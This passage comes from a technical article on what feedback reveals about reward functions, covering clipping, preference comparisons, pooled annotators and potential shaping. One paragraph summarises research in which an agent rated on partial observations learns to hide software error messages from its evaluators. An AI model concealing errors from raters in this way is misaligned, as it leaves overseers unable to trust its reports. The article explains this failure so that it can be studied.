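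van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, made a closer comparison. They took one agent and replaced clipping with a method called Pop-Art, which leaves the rewards alone but rescales the quantities that the network learns to predict. They point out that a clipped agent maximises how often it is rewarded instead of how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, far more than eating a pellet, but the clipped agent valued them equally. The unclipped agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

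The unclipped agent matched or beat the clipped one in 32 of 57 games. Its median advantage in human-normalised score was only 0.4%, but its mean advantage was 34%, with large gains in games such as Centipede and Gopher and substantial losses in others such as Video Pinball. In Time Pilot, the unclipped agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and it scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the clipped agent did better partly because both agents looked only about a dozen seconds ahead.

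*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with a different agent and found that clipping had a significant advantage overall, although it left the agent stuck with poor policies in some games, including Centipede. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes the advantage to the design of many Atari games, which happens to suit collecting many rewards regardless of size. The clipped agents did well because their objective was easier to learn and often close enough to the true one. But they had still lost the information about reward size, and they played worse where size mattered, as in Ms. Pac-Man.

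Designers can also shrink large numbers without merging them. Pohlen and colleagues applied the function

h(z) = sign(z) (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

to the agent's estimates of total future reward. It turns 1 into about 0.42 and 1,000 into about 40.6, so large values become manageable but remain distinct, and the agent can invert h exactly. Pohlen and colleagues prove that this preserves the best policy when the environment is deterministic. The proof doesn't extend to random environments, because an average of squashed values is not the squashed average, as with the film ratings. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this approach became the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari.

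### Why the loss is permanent

The Atari designers could turn clipping off because they still had the original scores, but a learner that has only the clipped rewards cannot recover those scores. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous about the reward function as the data itself. If two reward functions produce the same data, they also produce the same filtered data, the same reward model fitted to the data and the same policy trained on that model.

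Even a learner that chooses its own actions cannot distinguish R1 from R2 if they produce the same signal everywhere. Suppose the same learner runs in two environments that are identical except that the true objective is R1 in one and R2 in the other. It has no data at first, so its first action has the same probabilities in both environments. The signal that follows then has the same distribution in both, and so does the learner's history after one step. The learner picks its second action based on that history, so that action also has the same probabilities in both, and the argument repeats for every later step. However long the learner runs, it is exactly as likely to end up with any given policy under R1 as under R2.

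This guarantees some regret whenever no single policy is best under both reward functions. Suppose options A and B both read 1 after clipping. One is truly worth 1 and the other 5, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Let p be the probability that it chooses A, after seeing as much data as it likes. By the argument above, p is the same in both cases:

- If A is worth 5, the learner's expected loss is 4(1 − p).
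- If B is worth 5, its expected loss is 4p.

The two expected losses add up to 4 whatever p is, so at least one of them is 2 or more, and no policy can guarantee an expected loss below 2. A learner that tosses a coin loses 2 on average in either case. One that always chooses A loses nothing in the first case and 4 in the second.

The loss also recurs with every choice. Over 1,000 choices, the expected losses in the two cases add up to 4,000, so at least one of them is 2,000 or more. The loss also grows with the gap that clipping hides. If the better option is worth 1,600 instead of 5, every policy has an expected loss of about 800 or more per choice in at least one case.

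In partial monitoring, such problems are called hopeless. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) gives an example of a hopeless problem with two actions, one of which loses 0 and the other 1, and feedback that is always the same. This is the clipping example with losses a quarter of the size. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains that problems with finitely many actions and outcomes fall into four classes. Over T rounds, the best achievable worst-case regret is zero for trivial problems and grows like √T for easy ones, T^(2/3) for hard ones and T for hopeless ones. The average regret per round therefore approaches zero in every class except hopeless.

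### Le Cam's two-point bound

The argument about A and B is an extreme case of a method named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam. To show that a problem is hard, one picks two possible worlds that call for different decisions and shows that the data can't reliably tell them apart. In the version that van Rooyen and Williamson use, the worst-case expected regret of any learner is at least

ρ (1 − V) / 4.

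The *separation* ρ is the smallest regret, summed over the two worlds, that any one decision can have. V measures how much the distribution of the data differs between the worlds. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if no data could come from both.

For the clipped options, ρ is 4 and V is 0, so the bound is 1. This is correct but only half the true value of 2. The derivation counts a decision as a mistake if its regret is at least ρ/2, then treats every mistake as having only that minimum regret, which here is 2 instead of the actual 4. Because the data are identical in the two worlds, a learner is wrong at least half the time on average across them, so the derivation gives 2 × ½ = 1 instead of 4 × ½ = 2.

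The general bound also covers worlds whose data differ slightly. For one verdict on an answer that is either good or bad, V equals |J|, where J is the signal strength, and van Rooyen and Williamson show that n independent verdicts raise V to at most n|J|. If J = 0.01, the bound therefore stays above zero for at least the first 99 verdicts, but may reach zero with more. If J = 0, or if the data come from the two clipped options, V stays at 0 for any number of samples and the bound never shrinks.

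### When prior knowledge removes the ambiguity

A designer might reply that prior knowledge can supply the information missing from the signal. Skalse and colleagues note that researchers in reward learning often respond to ambiguity by adding assumptions until the data identify the reward. This works if the assumptions rule out every member of the ambiguity set except the true one.

A common assumption is that the reward is linear in a few features. In the cleaning robot example, the rewards are known only to be (2 + t, 3 − t, 1 + t) for some t. If a room's reward is also known to depend only on whether the room has running water, then the kitchen and the bathroom must have equal rewards, so 3 − t = 1 + t. This gives t = 1 and identifies the rewards as (3, 2, 2).

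In general, the assumption removes the ambiguity if no nonzero reward function built from the features lies in the kernel. Having few features isn't enough. If the hall and the bathroom had the same reward and the kitchen had its own, there would again be two unknown numbers, but both shifts would have the same total, and a total of 5 would fit both (2, 3, 2) and (3, 2, 3).

Features can sometimes also help the learner recover rewards hidden by clipping. If the learner knows that an object's reward is proportional to its size, and an object of size 1 has a reading of 0.5, then an object of size 10 must be worth 5, although its reading is clipped to 1. But if the smallest object has a reading of 1, the learner gets only a lower limit on the rewards.

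Another possible assumption is that the reward is *sparse*, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere. If at most one room has a nonzero reward, the totals identify the reward function. Totals of 5 and 0 mean that the hall is worth 5, and totals of 5 and 5 mean that the kitchen is. Two such reward functions differ in at most two rooms, but every nonzero member of the kernel changes all three, so no two of them give the same totals. By the same reasoning, a learner can identify a reward with at most k nonzero entries if every nonzero member of the kernel has more than 2k nonzero entries. If two rooms can have nonzero rewards, the totals no longer always identify the reward function. For example, totals of 5 and 4 fit (1, 4, 0), (5, 0, 4) and (0, 5, −1).

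The learner may also have a finite list of candidate objectives. Such a list, however long, removes the ambiguity if no two candidates on it produce the same signal. The clipping example had only two candidates, but they produced the same signal. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that clipping loses nothing in Pong, where no reward is above 1 or below −1.

All of these assumptions have to be true, but data can reveal only some of the false ones. Totals of 5 and 4 refute the theory that only the kitchen differs, because that theory requires equal totals. They don't refute the running-water theory, even if the true rewards are (2, 3, 1). In that case, the robot would settle on (3, 2, 2) and clean the hall, losing 1 each time it could have cleaned the kitchen. Every later total would still match its predictions.

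*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) applies the same algebra to people who compare an AI agent's work after seeing only part of it. Each row of its matrix B gives a rater's beliefs about what happened, given what the rater saw. If the learner knows B, the remaining ambiguity, apart from a harmless constant, is the part of B's kernel that rewards for individual states can produce. In one example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent hid errors, so the ratings determine only an average of the two cases' rewards, and they fit a reward function that strongly favours hiding errors. In a second example, about how much detail the agent logs, the ambiguity vanishes because the total reward must be a sum of rewards for individual states.

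### Priors that only weight the alternatives

A prior may make some candidates more probable than others without ruling any out. Under Bayes' rule, new data multiply the odds between two candidates by the ratio of the data's probabilities under each. Every possible observation has the same probability under two members of the same ambiguity set, so this ratio is always 1 and the odds never change.

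A learner that starts out 80% sure that A is the option worth 5 will still be 80% sure after a million clipped readings, and it will choose A every time. By its own estimate it loses an average of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 per choice, which is less than it would lose with the coin toss. But if B is the better option, it loses 4 on every choice, and no reading will correct it. A second learner that starts out 80% sure of B will see the same readings and always choose B.

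The learner's confidence can still rise. Suppose a learner assigns probabilities of 50% to (5, 1), 20% to (1, 5) and 30% to (0.5, 5), where the first number in each pair is A's reward. If both readings are 1, the third candidate is ruled out, because A's reading would have been 0.5. The odds between the two remaining candidates stay at 5 to 2, but the probability of (5, 1) rises from 50% to 71%, which looks like evidence that A is better.

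Such weights can still be useful if they are based on evidence from elsewhere. If options like A were better in 80% of similar problems, a learner that follows this prior will lose an average of only 0.8 per choice across such problems. But someone must have seen the unclipped rewards in those problems to calculate the 80%, because it can't be worked out from the clipped readings.

A learner without an explicit prior must also choose a reward function from the ambiguity set. The clipped Atari agents acted as if every positive reward were worth 1. That reward function is in the set, since clipping leaves it unchanged, but the clipped data fit the game's real score equally well.

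## Can noisy comparisons reveal more than exact ones?

People often find it hard to score behaviour numerically, so designers show them two examples and ask which is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the learner sees unlimited comparisons, a judge whose mistakes follow a known Boltzmann model reveals more about the reward than a judge who never makes mistakes.

With two options, the Boltzmann model is also known as the Bradley–Terry or logistic model. The probability p that a person chooses A over B is

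p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(A) − R(B)))),

and solving for the gap in reward gives

R(A) − R(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β.

With β = 1, a person who picks A 73% of the time values it 1 more than B, and a person who picks A 88% of the time values it 2 more. An error-free judge would always pick A in both cases, and would do the same if A were better by only 0.001. Exact comparisons therefore show which option is better but not by how much. Noisy choices also show which option is better, because people choose it more than half the time.

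When a task has many steps, people compare *trajectories*, which are complete runs from a starting state, or *fragments*, which are finite stretches of a run. Each is worth its total discounted reward. Skalse and colleagues state in Theorem 3.8 that noisy comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every step that can happen. This is possible even though a constant added to both options cancels, because a fragment can be empty, and an empty fragment is worth 0. For example, if people prefer a single step to an empty fragment 88% of the time, that step is worth 2.

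Complete trajectories provide no such zero point. According to Theorem 3.9, noisy comparisons of them cannot determine the rewards of unreachable steps or detect a change that adds the same amount to every trajectory's return. One such change adds a reward for entering a state and subtracts an amount that is equal after discounting for leaving it.

Theorem 3.10 shows that exact comparisons of fragments never reveal the unit of reward, because doubling every reward leaves every comparison unchanged. What else they reveal depends on the environment. At best they determine everything but the unit, except for the rewards of steps that can't happen, and at worst they determine only how the rewards of single steps rank and which of them are positive, zero or negative.

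### When the order is not enough

Suppose three outcomes are worth either 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 2 and 3. An exact judge ranks them the same way in both cases. The learner must choose between the middle outcome and an even gamble between the worst and the best. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average, so it is better than the middle outcome in the first case and worse in the second. A learner that knows only the order can't tell which case it is in, and a wrong choice lowers the expected value by 0.5. It could tell the cases apart with a logistic judge with β = 1, who would prefer the middle outcome to the worst 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second.

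Economists call the ranking of outcomes *ordinal* information and the sizes of the gaps between them *cardinal* information. In a deterministic environment, the learner can pick the highest-ranked outcome it can reach, but when actions have random results, it also needs the sizes of the gaps.

An exact judge can also supply cardinal information by comparing gambles. The learner offers a choice between the middle outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise, and varies q until the judge is indifferent. That happens at q = 1/3 in the first case and q = 2/3 in the second. By Theorem 3.12 of Skalse and colleagues, exact comparisons of gambles over trajectories determine the objective except for its unit and the changes that Theorem 3.9 already allows.

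Choosing a language model is also a choice between gambles, since nobody knows which prompts users will send. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare a model that corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, with one that improves the wording of two other answers, an improvement worth 0.2 each. The second model gives the better answer on two of the three prompts, but the first is far better overall. They prove that an algorithm cannot always select the best available model if it learns only which of two responses is better.

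### Where the extra information comes from

A logistic judge's mistakes reveal the gaps only because the learner knows how the chance of a mistake depends on the gap. If it doesn't know β, it can recover only β times the gap. A 73% preference could mean a gap of 1 with β = 1 or a gap of 0.1 with β = 10. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) points out that multiplying all rewards by 10 changes the choice probabilities but not the order. The learner can still compare gambles without knowing the unit, because the comparison depends only on ratios of gaps. However, it can't decide whether an improvement is worth a given price.

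The shape of the noise also matters. Suppose a person prefers the middle outcome to the worst 73% of the time, and the best to the middle 99% of the time. If the worst outcome is worth 0 and the middle one 1, the best is worth 5.6 under logistic noise but 4.8 under normally distributed noise. A gamble with a 20% chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, is then worth 1.12 under logistic noise and 0.96 under normal noise. From the same choices, the learner should therefore prefer the gamble to a guaranteed middle outcome if the noise is logistic, but not if it is normal.

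More comparisons can sometimes show that the assumed noise law is wrong, because gaps must add up. In this example, logistic noise predicts that the person prefers the best outcome to the worst 99.6% of the time, and normal noise predicts 99.8%. Telling these apart is possible but would take thousands of comparisons. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) studies the case where the curve relating gaps to choice probabilities is unknown but is known to be the same for every pair. With at least three responses to a prompt and a rich enough range of gaps, the requirement that gaps add up determines the rewards except for a common unit and a constant for each prompt.

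If the noise can take any form, choice frequencies may not reveal even which option a person values more. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, explain that a person may usually choose the option they value less on average. For example, someone's valuation of A relative to B might be +1 on 70% of days and −3 on the rest. This person picks A 70% of the time even though A is worth 0.2 less on average, which could not happen if the noise were symmetric.

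| What the learner knows about the noise | What unlimited choices reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing except that it averages zero | Not even which of two options is better |
| It is symmetric | Which of two compared options is better |
| The same unknown curve applies to every pair | With rich enough outcomes, the gaps up to a common unit |
| It is logistic, with unknown β | The gaps up to a common unit |
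| It is logistic, with known β | The gaps |

Whitfill and Slocum doubt that real choices fit the logistic model. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error, and about as many would prefer one without dangerous medical advice. The logistic model therefore infers that the two differences matter equally. But the mistakes in such comparisons reflect how easily people can see a difference, which need not match how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so a learner must estimate the frequencies from similar pairs.

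They also asked five people how much they would pay for improvements in more than 25,000 pairs of responses. The amounts were more sharply peaked and had thinner tails than a logistic distribution. This is weak evidence about the noise because the amounts also vary with real differences between pairs. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. This suggests the plain choices contained less information about importance, although the first model had the advantage of training on the kind of answer it had to predict.

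### Informative irrationality

Mistakes in comparisons are only one way people depart from perfect rationality. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of flaw, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control over chance. A learner that knew each person's flaw then inferred the reward from their behaviour. In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, seven of the eight flaws had some setting that allowed better inference than perfect rationality, given enough data. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

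A flaw helps the learner when it makes behaviour depend more on the reward. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues used four reward functions that differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so the learner found out almost nothing about the reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged if speed mattered little, but otherwise went off the road to overtake. That behaviour gave the learner about half the information it needed to identify the reward.

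Chan and colleagues also prove that a Boltzmann-rational person's choices can identify the reward completely even when a rational person's choices reveal nothing about it. In one family of problems, the same action is best under every candidate reward, so a rational person always takes it. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with a different probability under each candidate.

This requires a good model of the flaw. When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. Knowing the right kind of flaw was often enough, even if the learner was wrong about its strength. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* applies the same idea to language models by adjusting the logistic model for how well each annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. The resulting preference models gave more weight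 to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

More noise isn't always better. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, let a learner choose among teachers with different known values of β, and found that a less rational teacher was often more informative. Suppose the learner wants to know whether a gap is 1 or 2:

- A teacher with β = 1 picks the better option 73% or 88% of the time, and about a hundred comparisons will usually distinguish the two.
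- A teacher with β = 10 makes one mistake in 22,000 comparisons if the gap is 1 and one in 485 million if it is 2, so the learner may wait a very long time for a mistake.
- A teacher with β = 0.01 picks the better option 50.25% or 50.5% of the time, and the learner needs hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

*Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulations where the learner always assumed the same logistic noise. Less noise generally gave better estimates, but noise near the assumed level often did at least as well as very small noise.

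### Pooling people who disagree

So far, the choices have come from one person, or from several people whose choices the learner can tell apart. Training data for language models usually mix the choices of many anonymous people, and the learner is meant to maximise their average reward. Mixing the choices can hide how strongly each person prefers one option to another.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with two groups. Suppose 70% of people value A at 1 more than B, 30% value it at 10 less, and everyone chooses according to the logistic model with β = 1. On average, A is worth 2.3 less than B. The first group picks A 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins about 51% of comparisons. Fitting a single logistic model to these choices would give A a slightly higher value than B. If the minority valued A at 100 less, the average would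 fall to −29.3, but A would still win about 51% of the time.

The logistic curve is nonlinear, so the order of averaging and inverting matters, as it did with the film ratings. If the learner could question each person repeatedly and keep their answers separate, it could invert each person's frequencies first, then average the gaps, which would give the correct −2.3.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that anonymous comparisons cannot in general determine how options rank by average reward, whatever continuous curve relates reward gaps to choice probabilities. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average reward a learner can lose as a result. In their construction, a minority values one special option at 1 and all others at 0, while the majority values the special option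 at 0 and each of the others slightly. For example, suppose β = 5, the minority is just under a fifth of the population, and the majority values the other options at 0.1. Every option then wins half its comparisons against every other, so the learner can't tell which option is special, even though that option is worth about 0.20 on average and the others about 0.08.

For β = 5 and a large number of options, no method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average reward. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a majority of comparisons, achieves this bound. Fitting a single logistic reward has a weaker guarantee.

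That standard fit ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is how often each one wins against a randomly drawn alternative. Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reader B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reader C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so the standard fit ranks them first. The fit also depends on which pairs people compare, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys and found that changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the ranking for 20% of the questions.

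Aouad and colleagues explain part of this bias. When the differences between options follow a normal distribution, the standard fit gives people less weight the more certain their choices are, so people with very strong preferences have almost no influence on the result. Aouad and colleagues propose fitting only which option wins the majority. This recovers the order of the average rewards if disagreement is symmetric around the average, which it isn't in the 70/30 example. In a simulation that was based on real users and didn't assume symmetry, their method disagreed with the population's true average preference on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for the standard fit.

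Another remedy is to have one reader of each type judge every pair, and keep only the unanimous verdicts. The odds that a unanimous verdict favors one option are the product of the readers' individual odds. In the logistic model, each reader's odds are the exponential of their gap, so multiplying the odds adds the gaps. In the summary example, the gaps between medium and short are 1, −3 and 1, which sum to −1. Unanimous votes for medium are therefore e⁻¹, or 0.37, times as common as unanimous votes for short, and the learner can recover the average gap of −1/3. But the readers agree in only about 9% of cases, and the learner discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method of this kind that trains the policy directly must discard the disagreements to find the best policy.

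In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) recover the average preference of anonymous people who each make only one choice, by also recording how long the choice takes. They assume that a person accumulates noisy evidence for one option or the other until it reaches a threshold. This produces logistic choices, and people with stronger preferences decide faster. In the 70/30 example, the minority would take about a fifth as long as the majority on average. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time that makes the weighted choices average to the true mean gap, whatever the mixture of people. The learner can estimate the threshold from the same data if everyone shares it. If thresholds differ, a quick answer may come from a hasty person instead of one with a strong preference.

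## How much of the objective must be recovered to act well?

In the 70/30 example, people value A at 2.3 less than B on average, but a learner that only has to choose between A and B needs just the sign of that number. Skalse and colleagues turn this observation into a general criterion. Let f(R) be the signal that a reward function R produces, as before, and let g(R) be the decision that R calls for, such as the best option or the set of best policies. The signal is sufficient for the decision if, for all possible reward functions R1 and R2,

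f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2).

The learner can then pick any reward function that fits the signal. Even if it picks the wrong one, it will still make the right decision. Full identifiability is the special case where g(R) is R itself.

Suppose there are four possible reward functions for two options, A and B, and the learner sees either the gap between the two rewards or their total:

| | A | B | Best option | Gap, A − B | Total, A + B |
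|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3 | 1 | A | 2 | 4 |
| R2 | 4 | 2 | A | 2 | 6 |
| R3 | 1 | 3 | B | −2 | 4 |
| R4 | 2 | 5 | B | −3 | 7 |

R1 and R2 share one best option, and R3 and R4 share another. The gap divides the four functions into {R1, R2}, {R3} and {R4}. Functions with the same gap have the same best option, so knowing the gap is sufficient to choose it. The total divides them into {R1, R3}, {R2} and {R4}. R1 and R3 both have a total of 4 but have different best options, so a learner that sees only this total doesn't know which option to choose.

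A signal can be sufficient for one decision but not another. The learner can't determine from the gap alone whether to give up 3.5 for A, which is worthwhile under R2 but not R1.

The criterion is slightly too strict when options tie. If A is worth 2 and the signal is consistent with B being worth either 1 or 2, the set of best options differs between the two cases, but A is among the best in both. To avoid regret, the learner needs only one policy that is best under every objective in the ambiguity set.

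### Harmless ambiguities in a fixed environment

For a learner that acts over many steps, three kinds of change to the reward function preserve the ranking of all policies if the environment and the discount factor γ stay fixed.

The simplest is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

Another is *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It starts from a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state and is zero in any state that ends the episode. For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, the new reward is

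R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate terms cancel. The remaining positive term shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer, and it is exactly zero once the episode ends. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state, so the learner's actions cannot change it.

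For example, suppose γ is 0.9, the kitchen has a potential of 10, and every other state has a potential of 0. A robot then gets an extra 9 for entering the kitchen and loses 10 for leaving it a step later. Discounted to the moment of entry, the loss is also 9, so it cancels the gain.

The third change is *redistribution over successor states*. Suppose a delivery robot's shortcut gets it through 80% of the time and leaves it stuck the other 20%. If getting through is worth 1 and getting stuck is worth −1, the shortcut is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. A reward function that gives 0.5 for getting through and 1 for getting stuck also averages 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The second function rewards the robot for getting stuck, but both give every policy the same expected reward.

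Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically only if they differ by some combination of these three changes. If the learner needs only the set of best policies, even more of the reward function can stay unknown. In a one-step problem with three actions, rewards of 10, 9 and 0 give the same best action as rewards of 10, 0 and 9.

### When a known distortion needs no correction

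Some known distortions only scale and shift the average reward, and a learner can often ignore them. For example, if a checker has the same error rates everywhere and a positive J, the option with the highest pass rate is still the best in a single choice.

Over several steps, the expected total signal is J times the expected true total plus a for every step, suitably discounted. If all episodes have the same length, or none ever ends, the second part is the same for every policy and is again harmless. But it matters if the learner can influence how long an episode lasts. Take the checker with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, let γ be 0.9, and compare two ways of doing a task:

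- Finishing at once earns a true reward of 1 and an average signal of 0.9.
- Wasting a step and then finishing earns a true reward of 0.9, but its average signal is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.11.

A learner that maximises the raw signal will therefore waste time collecting false positives. Subtracting a from every verdict fixes this, and dividing by J is unnecessary. The subtraction is also unnecessary for a language model that gets one verdict per answer.

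Leaving a distortion uncorrected can cause more errors when it is a rising curve than when it is a straight line. If the average signal is the square of the average reward, as with the film ratings, the learner can still pick the best single option without correction, but it may misrank plans with several steps. Suppose one plan has two steps worth 0.6 each, and another has steps worth 0.9 and 0.2. Without discounting, the first plan has the higher true total (1.2 versus 1.1) but the lower total signal (0.72 versus 0.85), so the learner would choose the worse plan.

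Correction is also needed when the error rates differ between options, as when the prose answers outscored the better programs. Gajane and colleagues point out that two options can have the same average feedback but different rewards. For example, an option that succeeds 80% of the time under a checker with a = 0 and b = 0.1 has a pass rate of 72%, as does an option that succeeds 60% of the time under a checker with a = 0.3 and b = 0. A learner can tell these options apart if it knows the error rates, but not from the raw signal alone.

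Differences in the rates matter only between options that compete with each other. If a checker is harsher on geometry than on algebra but applies the same rates to all answers to a given question, the best answer to each question still has the highest pass rate. The difference between subjects would matter only if the model had to trade accuracy in one for accuracy in the other.

### What demonstrations leave open

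In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner tries to infer a demonstrator's reward function from the demonstrator's behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model, where an action's value is the total discounted reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learner who knows β and the demonstrator's whole policy can determine the reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution. If the learner has the wrong β, it also gets the scale of the reward wrong. In either case, it can rank all policies correctly.

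An optimal demonstrator reveals less, because it never takes an inferior action and so never shows how bad that action is. Its behaviour identifies the best policies if it takes each of the actions that tie for best at least some of the time. If it takes only one of them, the learner can't rule out that the others are worse, or that every reward is zero and all actions tie. According to Skalse and Abate, optimal behaviour also doesn't guarantee that the learner can recover the full ranking of policies, unless there is only one state with two actions. Skalse and colleagues note that this can matter in practice, because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy and end up with a worse one.

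These results assume that the demonstrator discounts exponentially, by a constant factor per step. Hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) for a constant k, seems to fit people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example with k = 1. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home is worth 0. Before buying, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person prefers it to going home. After buying, exercise is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home.

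Someone who foresees this change of mind won't buy the membership, and neither will someone who gets no benefit from exercise. They behave the same way, but the best plan, judged from the start, is for the first person to exercise and the second to go home. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour produced by non-exponential discounting generally fails to identify the optimal policy, even when the environment doesn't change.

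### When the environment changes

Even for exponential discounters, recovering the reward only at the level of policies, so that it gives the right decisions in the current environment, is not enough if the environment changes. Suppose heavy rain makes the delivery robot's shortcut riskier, so that the robot now gets stuck there half the time. The shortcut's true average value falls from 0.6 to 0, while the main road is still worth 0.4. A learner that settled on rewards of 0.5 for getting through and 1 for getting stuck now calculates an average of 0.75 for the shortcut. It keeps taking the shortcut and loses 0.4 per trip compared with the main road, even though its reward function led to perfect decisions before the rain.

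The error could be any size. Let x be the learner's reward for getting through and y its reward for getting stuck. To fit the original environment and have an average of L in the new one, they must satisfy

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.6

0.5x + 0.5y = L.

These equations have a solution for every L, namely x = 1 − 2L/3 and y = 8L/3 − 1. For example, rewards of about −65.7 and 265.7 average 0.6 before the rain and 100 after it.

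Skalse and colleagues apply this argument to every state and action at once in their Theorem 4.2. For any average rewards we choose for the states and actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some redistribution of the true reward has exactly those averages in the new environment and is still equivalent to the true reward in the old one. Two different lists of probabilities that each sum to 1 can't be multiples of each other, so the equations for the old and new averages always have a solution.

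Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both functions rank all policies identically, to a maximum of 1. They prove that if the training signal can't distinguish reward functions that differ only by redistribution, the ambiguity set always spans the full distance of 1 in the new environment, even if the probabilities changed only slightly and in only one state.

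These proofs allow arbitrarily large rewards, however. If the learner knows the range of possible rewards, a small change in the environment creates only a small ambiguity. Suppose it knows that all rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the risk of getting stuck rises from 20% to 21%, the shortcut's average reward must lie between 0.58 and 0.605, and the robot can safely keep using it. If the risk rises to 50%, the average could be anywhere from 0 to 0.75.

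The theorem also requires that rewards can vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, it can't be redistributed across next states, and a signal that reveals the long-run value of every action determines the reward uniquely. But the true reward may depend on the next state. In that case, a learner that assigns a fixed 0.6 to taking the shortcut will still assign 0.6 after the rain, even if the rain has changed where the shortcut is likely to lead.

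Even a true assumption may not help a learner that relies on demonstrations. Suppose "through" and "stuck" are states with rewards of their own, and the demonstrator has no meaningful choice in either. Its behaviour then reveals only the average value of taking the shortcut, and the two rewards can again trade off against each other. (An appendix by Skalse and colleagues implies that the assumption leaves Boltzmann-rational demonstrations with only potential shaping, but this example is an exception.)

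Feedback on individual trips avoids the problem, because the learner can compare a trip that got stuck with one that didn't. With either exact episode totals or noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, the learned reward may still differ from the true one by potential shaping, but not by redistribution. Since potential shaping is harmless under any transition probabilities, the learned reward will still work in the new environment, as long as every step possible there was also possible in training.

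Potential shaping causes trouble when the discount factor changes instead. In the kitchen example, the extra 9 for entering and the loss of 10 for leaving cancelled at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, the loss is discounted to 5 at the moment of entry, so each visit appears to gain 4. A larger potential would make this false gain larger.

| What the learner doesn't know | Same environment | New transition probabilities | New discount factor |
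|---|---|---|---|
| The scale of the reward | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Harmless | Can mislead |
| Redistribution over successor states | Harmless | Can mislead | Harmless |

If a learner will act only in the environment where it trained, it is enough to recover the reward up to differences that don't change the optimal policy. A designer who wants to reuse the learned reward in another environment needs to know which of these differences the feedback did not resolve.

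### Partial monitoring and the price of information

In partial monitoring, the learner's action and a hidden outcome determine both its loss and a symbol, and the learner sees only the symbol. It knows in advance the two tables that give the loss and the symbol for each action and outcome.

The loss itself may be impossible to estimate even when the best action is easy to find. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* gives this example, in which both actions produce the same symbol:

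| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Loss of B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
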